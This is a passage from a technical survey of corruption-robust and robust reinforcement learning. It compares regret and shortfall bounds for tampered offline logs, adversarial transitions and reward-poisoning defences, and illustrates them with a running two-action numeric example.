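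Most logs contain few or no records of some actions, which makes ξ tiny or zero. For this case, Zhang and colleagues compare the learner with any policy that the log covers reasonably well. They measure coverage by κ. For each state-action pair, they divide the share of steps that the policy spends on the pair by the pair's share of the records, and κ is the largest of these ratios. If the policy spends half its steps on a pair with 5% of the records, κ is at least 10.

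The penalty in item 4 is now essential. It lowers the estimate of an action with few records, so the learner avoids actions it cannot judge. In the tabular case, the part of the penalty that accounts for corruption is of order H√(ε/ν), where ν is the state-action pair's share of the records. With unlimited data, the shortfall is at most of order H²d√(κε). This bound is much weaker than one linear in ε, since √ε is 0.1 when ε is 0.01. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a better penalty could remove the square root.

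### Two environments behind one dataset

Part of this error is unavoidable. Suppose that risky succeeds with probability 0.7 in environment A and 0.5 in environment B, and that safe is worth 0.6 in both. In a log of 1,000 records of risky, the adversary changes 100 successes to failures in A and 100 failures to successes in B. Both logs then contain about 600 successes, so the learner cannot tell the environments apart and, as in the online case, must lose at least 0.05 in at least one of them. The same bound holds with a million records if the adversary changes the same fraction of them.

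Zhang and colleagues bring the size of the problem into this argument. Some state-action pair must appear in at most a share 1/d of the records, where d = SA. By corrupting only that pair's records, the adversary can falsify a share dε of them. If the learner could collect the pair's reward again at almost every step, the resulting loss is about H times as large. For every algorithm, there is an MDP in which the shortfall is of order dHε with probability at least 1/4, even if the algorithm decides in advance how to distribute the records and the adversary changes only rewards.

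If 5% of the records in the example concern risky and ε is 1%, the adversary can falsify a fifth of those records. It can then make success rates of 0.8 and 0.4 both look like 0.6, and the unavoidable loss rises from 0.05 to 0.1. In classical problems of robust statistics, such as estimating an average, the error need not grow with the number of dimensions. Here it can grow, because the learner has to solve d separate estimation problems and the adversary can concentrate on one of them.

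A variant of the argument shows why the learner must know ε when coverage is uneven. Suppose 2% of the records in a log are for action 1, with an average reward of 0.75, and the rest are for action 2, with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is clean, action 1 is better by 0.25. If 1% of the records are false, they may make up half of the records for action 1, whose true average may then be 0.25, so action 2 is better by 0.25. A learner that does well on every clean log has to choose action 1, so it loses 0.25 if the log is corrupted, even though 98% of the records are for the better action. Zhang and colleagues show that this loss can reach 0.5 when every record for action 1 is false.

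An online learner can avoid this problem by trying action 1 in half of its episodes. An adversary who corrupts 1% of all episodes could then falsify at most 2% of those tries. This is why the online algorithms in the previous section could adapt to an unknown amount of corruption.

### Unbounded rewards and very many features

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies a single stream of experience in which transitions are genuine but each reward is false with probability ε. As in Huber's original model, the corruption occurs at random times and a false reward can be arbitrarily large. The algorithm keeps the past rewards of every state-action pair and estimates their mean after trimming extreme values. In case the trimming fails, it also rejects any estimate outside a range that narrows as data accumulate.

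After T steps, the error in the Q values is of order 1/√T + √ε, ignoring other factors. Maity and Mitra prove that no method can avoid the √ε if genuine rewards are assumed only to have finite variance. With ε = 0.01, a genuine reward distribution could give a reward of 10 once in 100 times and add only about 1 to the variance. An adversary can imitate it with false rewards of 10, which shift the average by 0.1, or √ε. If all rewards had to lie between 0 and 1, the same share of false rewards could shift the average by at most 0.01.

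In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) consider logs with fewer records than features, where the bounds of Zhang and colleagues give no guarantee even on clean data. They assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, but the learner does not know which. The adversary may alter whole trajectories, up to a fraction ε of them.

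Subtracting a penalty from each action's estimate, as in item 4 above, works badly here because the relevant features are unknown. The learner has to allow for uncertainty in all the features, which makes the penalties too large. Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, in which the critic makes a pessimistic estimate of a whole policy's value and the actor improves the policy. If the log covers the best policy, their bound is of order H³√(sκε), compared with H³√(dκε) for Zhang and colleagues. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

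The guarantee can still depend on the number of features, d, through κ. If the best policy always takes an action that makes up only 1/d of the records, κ equals d. The more accurate of the two regression methods for uneven coverage has a squared error that grows like ε, but it is intractable in general because it has to search over subsets of features. The efficient method's squared error grows like √ε, which is 0.1 instead of 0.01 when 1% of the data are false.

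### A number the designer chooses and a number the attacker sets

Wang and Zou call R a "design parameter" and assume that the algorithm knows it. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), makes the same assumption and speeds up robust Q-learning by starting from values predicted by a language model. The assumption is harmless because R, like the radius ρ, is part of the objective.

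In the dataset model, ε is the fraction of logged records that were tampered with. An algorithm that takes ε as an input needs an upper bound on this fraction, and the bound can be wrong. An auditor could check it by comparing randomly chosen records with an independent source. If 10 of 100 disagreed, ε would be around 10%. The same audit could not be used to estimate R, which concerns the deployed environment.

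With more clean data, Wang and Zou's algorithm approaches the exact robust values for whatever R the designer chose. The learner of Zhang and colleagues, however, is left with some error at a fixed ε, no matter how much data it receives.

Wang and Zou (2022) describe corruption-robust learning as "fundamentally different" from their own problem, but their 2021 experiments come close to it. They disturbed the transitions during training by sending the learner to a random state with a fixed probability, then tested the policy in the undisturbed environment. The uncertainty set was therefore centred on the disturbed kernel instead of the clean one.

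## An environment that stays partly adversarial

Corruption bounds of order √K + C guarantee nothing when an adversary acts in a fixed share of all episodes. Robust regret in a clean environment measures a worst case that never occurs during training. Neither fits a learner whose adversary acts during training and never stops. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities are a fairly good model of the objects the robot handles but not of the people around it, who may also change their behavior in response to the robot.

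### Arbitrary transitions at unknown places

Lim, Xu and Mannor (2013) study a partly adversarial environment in *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Every state-action pair has an uncertainty set that the learner knows. At some pairs, the next state follows a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. At the others, an adversary may pick any distribution from the set on each visit, and its choice may depend on the history and the learner's strategy. The learner does not know which pairs are adversarial and sees only the next state, not the distribution that produced it.

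The benchmark is the minimax policy of a planner who knows which pairs are adversarial and the true distribution at every other pair. Regret is the robust value of that policy, summed over the episodes, minus the reward the learner collects.

In the running example, suppose the uncertainty set for the risky action contains every distribution over the good and the bad state. If the action's outcome is arbitrary, its worst-case value is 0, so the minimax policy takes the safe action and the benchmark is 0.6. If the risky action succeeds with a fixed probability of 0.8, the planner is given this probability and the benchmark rises to 0.8.

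| Outcome of risky | Benchmark | Planner who treats every pair as adversarial | Learner of Lim and colleagues, long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, success rate 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Arbitrary, but succeeds 80% of the time throughout | 0.6 | 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Arbitrary, fails from some episode onwards | 0.6 | 0.6 | About 0.6 or more |

No data can distinguish the top two rows, but the learner does not need to distinguish them because it plays risky in both. In the middle row, its regret is negative.

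The curse of support shift disappears because the learner is scored on the rewards it actually receives. In the hard example for learning from clean episodes, the learner earns 3 per episode while the adversary leaves it in the good state, more than the robust value of 2.79. If the adversary sends it to the bad state, the learner gets the data that clean training never provides.

### Trusting a pair until it disappoints

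The algorithm of Lim and colleagues, OLRM, keeps a list of pairs that it treats as adversarial. The list starts empty.

1. Plan backwards from the last step. For pairs on the list, use the worst distribution in the uncertainty set. For all other pairs, use the observed frequencies with an optimistic bonus.
2. Play the resulting policy. After every step, run a check on the pair just tried.
3. If the pair fails the check, add it to the list and plan again. Also plan again whenever the number of tries of some pair has doubled.

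The check compares two sums over the n visits to a pair. One adds up the value that the algorithm predicted for the next state, and the other adds up the estimated value of the state that actually followed. The pair fails if the predictions exceed the outcomes by more than

5H√(nS log(4SAHτ²/δ)),

where τ is the number of steps played so far and δ is the allowed probability of error. The check is one-sided. A pair whose outcomes look nothing like draws from a fixed distribution still passes if they are good enough.

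Suppose the threshold in the running example is replaced with 4√n, risky succeeds in 800 of its first 1,000 tries, and the two sums are equal at that point. After that, the adversary makes every try fail. Each failure adds 0.8 to the gap, which reaches the threshold after about 171 failures. OLRM then puts risky on the list, values it at 0 and switches to safe. By then it has earned 800 in 1,171 episodes, compared with 703 for always playing safe. Without the check, it would have waited until the count reached 2,000 to update its frequencies, and would have been 400 behind always playing safe.

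In a review published online by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, a referee asked what happens if the adversary behaves well for a long time and turns malicious only after the threshold has grown. Lim and colleagues replied that the threshold grows only like √n, while the gap grows with every bad outcome. After a million tries the simplified threshold is 4,000, and the adversary can cause about 5,000 failures before the check catches it. Those failures leave the learner 3,000 worse off than playing safe would have, but it had already gained 200,000 over safe while the adversary behaved well.

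The proof rests on three facts, each of which holds with high probability. Pairs with a fixed distribution never fail the check. The planned value never falls below the benchmark, because even an undetected adversarial pair has produced next states at least as good, on average, as its worst case. And as long as a pair passes, the rewards that follow it stay close to the plan. Regret is therefore at most of order

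SH^(3/2)·√(AK),

up to logarithms. Lim and colleagues note that this has the same dependence on S and A as the bound for UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm, in an environment without any adversary. The bound contains no corruption budget, and it holds even if the adversary acts in all K episodes.

With three states, two actions, H = 2 and δ = 0.05, the constants make the true threshold so high that the risky action cannot fail the check until it has been tried nearly 8,000 times.

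### Why an average can hide a loss

In a one-step problem, the learner could do without the check. If it updated its average after every try of risky, it would also leave in time, because the average is exactly what risky has earned it. Lim and colleagues construct an example with several steps in which this protection fails.

In the units of the running example, the learner can take safe for 0.6 or choose between a long and a short route. The long route passes through a junction that leads either straight to a reward of 0.8 or to a crossing. The short route goes directly to the crossing, from which the learner reaches either 0.8 or 0.1. The adversary controls both the junction and the crossing.

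In the first 2,000 episodes, the learner tries each route 1,000 times and always earns 0.8. The adversary then makes the long route lead to the crossing, and the crossing lead to 0.1. After 1,000 more episodes on the long route, the learner has seen 1,000 good and 1,000 bad outcomes at the crossing, so it values the crossing at 0.45. It has gone from the junction straight to 0.8 half the time and to the crossing half the time, so it values the long route at (0.8 + 0.45)/2 = 0.625. That is still above the 0.6 it would get from safe, so it keeps taking the long route. It has earned 1,700 over 3,000 episodes, 100 less than if it had always chosen safe. If every phase is ten times as long, the loss is ten times as large.

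The estimate is wrong because the good outcomes at the crossing came from the short route, in a period when the long route did not lead there. The learner combines its data as if what happens at the crossing did not depend on when it arrives. An adversary that changes the junction and the crossing together violates this assumption. OLRM detects that the reward at the crossing is lower than predicted and adds the crossing to the list. It then finds that the reward at the junction is also lower than predicted, and returns to safe.

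Lim and colleagues ran a version of this example for several million steps, with a safe reward of 0.18, a good reward of 0.25 and a bad reward of 0.01. Their algorithm collected more reward than the minimax policy, and UCRL2 collected less. A planner that treated every state-action pair as adversarial did poorly. One referee found that the experiment "does not really show anything interesting", and another called it a toy problem built to make UCRL2 fail. Both descriptions are fair to the experiment's scope, since it illustrates the construction but gives no evidence about how often real environments behave this way.

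The referees' more serious objection was that the learner must know the uncertainty sets. One called the setting contrived because the learner knows the sets but not the ordinary probabilities. Lim and colleagues answered that learning the sets too was one of their ultimate goals, and the conference paper mentions preliminary results for nested families of sets. The abstract of the journal version, published in 2016, describes an algorithm that adapts its level of protection without knowing the true uncertainty model.

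The choice of benchmark also limits the guarantee. If an adversary makes the first 50 tries of risky fail and then disappears, risky still counts as an adversarial pair, so the benchmark is 0.6. A learner that switches to safe has a regret of only 30 against this benchmark, but its clean regret is nearly 2,000 over 10,000 episodes.

### Hard to learn and hard to compute

A more ambitious benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, which Jin and colleagues used for corrupted episodes. In the middle row of the table, where risky is arbitrary but succeeds 80% of the time, this benchmark would be 0.8 instead of 0.6. Lim and colleagues avoided it because Yu and Mannor had shown in 2009 that small changes in transition probabilities can cause large regret against this benchmark. Later work found two separate obstacles, one to how much the learner can find out and the other to how much it can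 calculate.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, proved the limit on learning given in the corruption section, a lower bound exponential in H. A Markov game is an MDP in which an opponent's actions also affect rewards and transitions, and here the learner cannot see those actions. The proof uses a lock with two states at every step, one on the path to a reward and one off it. The opponent randomly assigns the two states' labels each episode. The action that stays on the path depends on the label and on one hidden bit per step, which never changes.

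In the ordinary combination lock from the corruption section, an optimistic learner could find the correct path by recognising dead ends. Here the next label is a coin flip whichever action the learner takes, so it cannot tell whether it has left the path. The only information comes from the final reward, which the learner receives only if it guesses all H bits correctly. It therefore has to try the combinations one by one, as in a bandit problem with one arm per combination, and more computing power does not help.

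The difficulty disappears if the learner sees the whole transition function after each episode. In 2013, *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions*, by Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, gave an algorithm that compares a set of policies by what each would have lost. Its regret grows like the square root of the product of time and the logarithm of the number of policies, under an assumption about how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. For episodic problems, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* gives a bound of √(H³SK log A) and proves that no algorithm can improve it by more than a constant factor. It also shows that a learner that sees the transitions in full avoids regret exponential in H even if it sees only its own losses.

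With ten states, two actions, H = 10 and a million episodes, that bound is about 83,000 out of a possible ten million, ignoring constants. But the algorithm has to keep a weight for each of 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, which makes it impossible to run even though the problem is statistically easy to learn.

No one is likely to find a fast method that works in general. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that an efficient algorithm would also solve the problem of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers use as a basis for secure schemes. The task in that problem is to find a hidden subset of positions in random strings of bits. Each string has a label, sometimes wrong, that records whether the bits in those positions include an odd number of ones.

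Learning noisy parities can be written as a sequential decision problem. The state records the parity of the bits included so far. At step h the learner either includes bit h, which flips the state if the bit is 1, or skips it. At the end it loses 1 if the state disagrees with the label. The bits, and therefore the transitions, change in every episode. The policy that includes exactly the hidden subset is wrong only when noise has flipped the label, and an efficient learner with low regret would soon do nearly as well. On purely random labels, no learner can do better than guessing. An efficient low-regret learner could therefore distinguish noisy parities from random labels, which no known efficient algorithm can do.

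The parity argument is safer to rely on than earlier claims that the problem is computationally hard. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2004), in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, gave efficient algorithms for rewards that change over time and wrote that the problem becomes computationally hard if the dynamics change too. Their 2009 article, *Online Markov Decision Processes*, keeps the dynamics fixed. In a preprint of March 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori and his co-authors still described it as an open problem whether an efficient algorithm exists. NeurIPS published both the final paper and a referee's report on it, which mentions an unnamed earlier hardness claim that its proponents had retracted.

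In games, too, one obstacle can occur without the other. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) studies a setting where the learner finds out the opponent's policy after each episode. It obtains regret of order √(S²AH⁴K) against the best Markov policy in hindsight, whatever policies the opponent uses. A Markov policy chooses its action from the current state and step alone.

### A few adversarial steps

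Regret can be exponential when every transition is adversarial, but in some environments only a few are. In a communication network, for example, only one router may be vulnerable. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* assumes that transitions are arbitrary at Λ of the H steps in an episode and follow a fixed unknown kernel at the others. Losses may change arbitrarily at every step. The learner knows which steps are adversarial and competes with the best policy in hindsight.

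Methods for losses that change between episodes usually work with the probability that a policy reaches each state. An adversarial step makes these probabilities change between episodes too, even for a fixed policy. The paper splits each probability into two factors. The first is the probability of reaching the state given a particular outcome of the adversarial steps, which depends only on the policy and the fixed kernel. The second is the probability of that outcome in the current episode. The learner optimizes the first factor and treats the second as part of the episode's loss.

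If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the main term of the regret against Markov policies is

H·√(S³A^(Λ+1)·K).

The exponent contains Λ in place of H. With two actions, five adversarial steps in an episode of 20 contribute a factor of √(2⁶) = 8. In the lock of Tian and colleagues, every step is adversarial, so the factor is √(2²⁰), about 1,000. When transitions are adversarial, the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier in the episode. The bound for competing with such policies is larger because it also includes the number of states raised to a power that grows with Λ.

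Knowing which steps are adversarial removes the additive corruption penalty. Unlike √K + C, the bound above does not depend on the size or number of the changes, so it holds even if the adversary makes arbitrarily large changes at those steps in every episode.

If the learner does not know which steps are adversarial, the paper's method runs one copy of the algorithm for each possible choice of Λ steps and uses a bandit algorithm to select among them. For H = 20 and Λ = 2, there are 190 copies. Each copy learns only from episodes in which it is in control, so the learner must also occasionally pick copies at random, and its regret rises to order K^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, K^(2/3) is 10,000 for a million episodes, while √K is 1,000. The authors doubt that this rate is optimal.

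OLRM achieves regret of order √K without being told which state-action pairs are adversarial. This is possible because it is given the uncertainty sets and its regret is measured only against the minimax policy. In the running example, if the risky action behaves arbitrarily but succeeds 80% of the time on average, OLRM guarantees about 0.6, while the algorithm for known adversarial steps guarantees about 0.8.

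### Learning the sets themselves

Appel and Kosoy drop the assumption that the learner knows the uncertainty sets. In each round, the learner makes a decision, sees an outcome and receives a reward that depends on both. A model assigns to each decision a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment, which they call nature, may pick any distribution from the set in each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner starts with a class of models and knows only that at least one is true, meaning that nature always picks from that model's sets. An episode of reinforcement learning counts as one round, with the policy as the decision and the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards as the outcome.

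The maximin value of a model is the highest expected reward that a decision can guarantee when nature picks the worst distribution in its set. Regret over K rounds is K times this value minus the expected total reward, under the worst behavior of nature that the model allows. Appel and Kosoy do not compare against the best decision in hindsight, citing the exponential lower bound of Tian and colleagues.

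Several models of an environment can be true at once. In the running example, three possible models are that risky succeeds with probability exactly 0.8, with some probability of at least 0.7, or with any probability at all. Their maximin values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the success rate stays at 0.8, all three models are true, and a learner with low regret on every model in the class must earn about 0.8. If the rate varies between 0.7 and 0.9, the first model is false and the guarantee falls to 0.7. The setting of Lim and colleagues cannot express this middle case when the known set contains every distribution, because each state-action pair has either a fixed distribution or one that can vary over the whole set. Appel and Kosoy accordingly call that setting "a very narrow special case" of the new framework.

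The algorithm alternates between predicting and deciding. The predictor works like a betting market in which each model has a bettor, who gains when the model is true and the market's forecast lies outside the model's set. Since the total wealth is fixed, no bettor can keep winning for long, so the accumulated error against a true model is at most about the logarithm of the number of models. With 1,000 models and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound is ln(1,000/0.01), or about 12.

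A forecast can be consistent with the true model and still be too high. If the model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never contradicts the model. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecast exceeds the reward.

The learner then chooses a probability distribution over decisions that keeps its regret small if any model the forecast nearly fits is true, because the next round will provide little evidence about these models. It can accept more regret under models that fit badly, because playing will soon provide evidence for or against them. Appel and Kosoy measure how much regret a model can cause while remaining hard to detect, and call this the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. The regret bound is twice this coefficient times K, plus terms for the forecast's errors.

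For robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions, this gives regret of order √(H²S³AK) when rewards are scaled so that an episode's total is about 1. The learner does not have to identify the full uncertainty sets, because it is enough to learn, for each state and step, that some recommended action has at least a certain worst-case value. Appel and Kosoy show that every robust MDP in their class can be replaced by a simpler model of this form without loss.

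The previous best bound for this problem came from Tian and colleagues. Their algorithm, V-OL, does not estimate transition probabilities, because they cannot be learned when the opponent's actions are hidden. It stores one value for each state and step, runs a small bandit algorithm in every state and gives recent observations more weight. Against the minimax value, its regret is of order H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3) for large K. With rewards of up to 1 per step in both bounds, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound of Appel and Kosoy is smaller once K exceeds S⁷A. With ten states and two actions, that threshold is 20 million episodes. V-OL is also efficient, unlike the algorithm of Appel and Kosoy.

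*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why the regret of methods that learn state by state stays at K^(2/3). Suppose a state causes no loss in the first 990,000 of a million episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average of the loss rises only to 0.01, so over those last episodes the earlier steps receive estimated losses that add up to less than 100, while the real losses add up to 10,000. The same lag misled the optimistic learner at the crossing. Forgetting old data faster shortens the lag but leaves fewer observations to average out noise. If the learner remembers W episodes, the lag adds about W to the regret and the noise adds about K/√W. The two are equal at W = K^(2/3), so the regret is also about K^(2/3).

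Liu and colleagues get a √K bound with a different method. It keeps a list of possible tables of future losses and weights each table by how well whole episodes support it. Their bound is H^(3/2)S√(AK), where S now counts the states across all steps. The list contains up to (HK + 1)^S tables, which is about 8 × 10¹⁸ for three states, H = 2 and a million episodes.

They also use a stricter benchmark, which *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced. It takes the worst case only over what the opponent actually did in each state, not over everything it could have done. If risky succeeded with probability 0.8 in every episode, the benchmark is 0.8, even though the opponent could have done worse. If the probability was 0.5 in some episodes, the benchmark is 0.6.

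The opponent in Liu and colleagues' game is weaker than nature in a robust MDP in one respect, because it must choose its action without seeing the learner's. In the earlier example with two actions that pay 50 or 100, hiding the learner's action raised the guaranteed reward from 55 to 75. Appel and Kosoy's bound concerns the lower guarantee, where nature sees the action, so it does not carry over to the game.

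| Source | What the learner knows in advance | Benchmark | Growth with K | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | The uncertainty sets | Minimax policy for the true environment | √K | Yes, if the worst case in each set is easy to find |
| Tian and colleagues | Neither sets nor transitions | Minimax value of the game | K^(2/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | A class of possible models | Maximin value of any true model | √K | No |
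| Liu and colleagues | Neither sets nor transitions | Worst case over the behavior shown | √K | No |
| *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* | Which Λ steps are adversarial | Best policy in hindsight | √K, with a factor exponential in Λ | For history-dependent policies, if Λ is fixed |

When OLRM detects an adversarial pair, it can immediately look up the worst case in the known set, but a learner without the sets has to infer the worst case from an adversary that may not yet have shown it. Appel and Kosoy asked in 2025 whether a polynomial-time algorithm could still achieve regret of order √K, and Liu and colleagues list the same question as open for their game.

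## Using each guarantee against the other threat

Papers usually treat the two kinds of robustness separately, but a guarantee against one threat can imply something about the other. A planner can treat possible tampering as uncertainty about the kernel and solve a robust MDP, and a corruption-robust learner can treat a changed environment as corruption in every training episode. Bounds below without a named source are short calculations for MDPs with finitely many states and actions, not published theorems.

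### A robust MDP built on tampered records

Suppose an adversary may have falsified up to C records in a log, and the log shows n records of some state-action pair. Even if all C false records belong to this pair, they shift its observed frequencies by at most C/n in total variation distance. Chance adds a sampling error β, which shrinks like 1/√n. The clean transition probabilities therefore lie within

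η = C/n + β

of the recorded frequencies. This also holds if the adversary can rewrite the states and actions in the records, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues. One replacement removes at most one genuine record from a pair and adds at most one false one.

A planner can solve the robust MDP with a ball of radius η around the recorded frequencies. The clean kernel lies inside this set, so the policy earns at least its robust value in the clean environment. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) states this lower bound for untampered logs, where it holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true kernel. The same bound applies to tampered logs with a larger set, but false rewards between 0 and 1 require deducting up to a further C/n per step.

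If every pair has radius η, the policy's shortfall against the best clean policy is also at most ηH(H − 1). The planner's policy earns at least its robust value, which is at least the robust value of the best clean policy. The clean kernel and the worst kernel for the best clean policy are each within η of the records, so they are within 2η of each other. The bound then follows from the earlier argument for a deployed kernel outside the set.

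Suppose the running example has 100 records of risky and no sampling error. If the adversary turns 21 successes into failures, the recorded success rate is 0.59 and the worst case is 0.38. The planner picks safe and earns the guaranteed 0.6, which is 0.2 below the clean optimum of 0.8 and within the loss bound of 0.42.

| Clean success rate | Altered records | Recorded rate | Plain learner picks | Worst case, radius 0.21 | Robust planner picks | Best clean action |
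|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 successes to failures | 0.59 | Safe | 0.38 | Safe | Risky |
| 0.8 | 15 successes to failures | 0.65 | Risky | 0.44 | Safe | Risky |
| 0.5 | 21 failures to successes | 0.71 | Risky | 0.50 | Safe | Safe |

Worst-case planning helps in the bottom row, where the adversary makes a bad action look good. It cannot help when the adversary makes a good action look bad, because it lowers an estimate that is already too low. In the middle row it turns a correct choice into a wrong one. The planner would pick safe even from an uncorrupted log, because the other action's worst-case estimate is 0.80 − 0.21 = 0.59, which is below the estimate for safe.

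The robust planner's shortfall bound is no better than that of a plain learner, which trusts the recorded frequencies. The plain learner may undervalue the best policy by ηH(H − 1)/2 and overvalue its own by the same amount, which gives the same total of ηH(H − 1). With equal radii, the robust planner's advantage is that it computes a value its policy will reach. When the log covers every state and action well, Zhang and colleagues subtract no penalty and do not need to know the false share ε either, provided that their regression method works without it.

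*Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* also criticizes worst-case planning for relying on a single pessimistic kernel. Policies that tie under that kernel may differ greatly under others. For example, if the log showed 81 successes, risky would have a worst case of 0.60 at radius 0.21 and tie with safe, although its recorded rate would be far higher.

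### One radius for the whole log

The adversary can put all its false records on one state-action pair, so a single radius for the whole log is either too small for that pair or too large for the others. Suppose 20 of a log's 2,000 records (1%) are false, and a designer sets ρ = 0.01 everywhere. If risky has 100 records and a clean success rate of 0.5, the adversary can raise its recorded rate to 0.70. The planner then computes a worst-case success rate of 0.69, but the actual rate is 0.5.

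A single radius large enough for every state-action pair is C/n, where n is the number of records for the pair with the fewest. If C = 20 and that pair has 20 records, the radius is 1 and the ball contains every distribution. Using this radius everywhere lets the adversary choose every transition distribution in the MDP, even for pairs with 1,000 genuine records.

The solution is to give each state-action pair its own radius. A pair with 1,000 records gets 0.02, one with 100 gets 0.2, and one with 20 gets 1. Rectangular sets allow this without extra computation. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses such sets for clean logs, solving the ordinary offline problem as a robust MDP centred on the empirical kernel, with each pair's radius inversely proportional to its number of records.

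With separate radii, the robust planner has an advantage over the plain learner. Its shortfall is at most the sum of 2η(s, a)(H − h) over the steps h of an episode, averaged over the pairs that the best clean policy visits. If that policy stays on well-recorded pairs, the shortfall is small even if the other records are poor. The plain learner has no such bound, because its policy may visit a rarely recorded pair that the adversary has made attractive.

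The deduction from a pair's value is at most H·C/n, because no next state can be worth more than H. This bound equals Hε/ν, where ν is the pair's share of the log. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the corruption bonus Lykouris and colleagues use online has the same size in the tabular case. Zhang and colleagues' own penalty, H√(ε/ν), is larger whenever ν exceeds ε. With H = 10, ε = 0.01 and ν = 0.05, the bound is 2 and their penalty is about 4.5.

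Zhang and colleagues chose the larger penalty because the smaller one works poorly in linear MDPs when the data barely covers some direction. They compared both in a simulation with a million records, three features and 1% contamination. When the data covered all directions, the smaller penalty stayed close to the largest error the adversary could cause. As coverage of one direction vanished, it rose far above that error, while the larger penalty stayed bounded. A ball in a finite table doesn't have this problem, since no row can move by more than probability 1.

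Giving each state-action pair its own radius cannot protect against false records when the log is spread over too many pairs. At least one pair has at most 1/(SA) of the records, so its radius is at least SAε, capped at 1. If 1% of the records are false, that radius reaches 1 at 100 pairs. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their lower bound, which rules out a useful worst-case guarantee once the number of features d reaches 1/ε.

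### Sets that leave out the clean kernel

The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. A Kullback–Leibler or χ² ball around the recorded frequencies contains no kernel that reaches an unrecorded next state. Suppose the risky action succeeds 95% of the time, and an adversary rewrites the 5 failures in 100 records as successes. Every kernel in the ball then gives a success rate of 1, whatever the radius, so the guaranteed lower bound of 1 is false. A total variation ball works only if its definition allows kernels that reach unrecorded next states, as the definition used by Lu and colleagues does.

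The R-contamination set also fails, even though it has the same form as Huber's model of contaminated data. If the clean rate is 0.5 and the recorded rate is 0.71, a set with R = 0.21 gives a worst case of 0.79 × 0.71 = 0.56, still above the clean rate. This happens because the set mixes new outcomes into the recorded row, while undoing the contamination requires removing false records. Lowering the worst case to 0.5 requires R of about 0.30.

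*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the ball with a set based on the attacker's goal. The attacker makes the smallest change to the reward function that will get the learner to adopt a target policy. The defender maximises its worst-case performance over all original reward functions consistent with such an attack. The paper proves lower bounds on how well the resulting policies perform.

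A one-step version of the example shows how much this information can help. Suppose the average reward is 0.8 for risky and 0.6 for safe. An attacker who wants safe to lead by 0.01, and who minimises the sum of squared changes, lowers risky to 0.695 and raises safe to 0.705. A defender who knows the attacker's method can infer that the original rewards also add up to 1.4 and that risky's was at least 0.695. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin gives an average reward of 0.7 for every such pair of rewards, and no other policy has a higher worst case. A planner who only allows for an error of up to 0.105 in each reward picks safe and gets 0.6.

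### A corruption-robust learner in a changed environment

In the opposite case, a corruption-robust learner trains in an untampered simulator where the risky action succeeds with probability 0.8, but the real rate is 0.5. The learner returns the risky action, as its theorem guarantees, and loses 0.1 per episode no matter how long it trains.

The theorem still applies if we treat the real environment as clean and the simulator as a corrupted version of it. Every training episode then counts as corrupted, so C = K and the bound of Lykouris and colleagues guarantees nothing.

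Counting total deviation is more useful because the √K + C bound of Wei and colleagues then applies. If each simulator row is within δ of the real one, C grows in proportion to δK, so the average shortfall per episode tends to a value of order δ, times factors such as powers of H.

A learner without protection against corruption has a bound of the same kind. The argument for the plain learner on tampered records shows that if it finds the best policy for the simulator, that policy loses at most δH(H − 1) in reality. In the example, δ = 0.3 gives a bound of 0.6, and the actual loss is 0.1. Corruption theory therefore adds nothing here to the ordinary bound for planning with a slightly wrong model.

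The result improves if the simulator is most accurate where accuracy matters most. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) studies model errors that are proportional to how far an action or policy falls short of the best one, and shows how to handle them with any corruption-robust algorithm. The idea carries over to a simulator. Suppose regret is at most a√K + bC, and the corruption in each episode is at most θ times the real shortfall of the policy played. Then C is at most θ times the regret. Moving that term to the left-hand side gives

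Regret ≤ a√K / (1 − bθ),

provided that bθ is below 1. The average loss then shrinks to zero even though every episode is corrupted. In the example, the simulator overstates the value of risky by 0.3, three times its real shortfall of 0.1. If the simulator had given a success rate of 0.55, the error would have been half the shortfall, and safe would have remained the better action in both environments.

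Corruption-robustness is also useful if the learner keeps learning after deployment. Suppose it plays 1,000 episodes in the simulator and then a million in reality. The simulator episodes then count as a limited amount of early corruption, which totals 2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 600 in the units of Wei and colleagues. Leaving out other factors, their √K + C bound is about 1,600, and the simulator episodes add at most about 600 of that. The bound of Lykouris and colleagues does not help here because it is already uninformative at C = 1,000.

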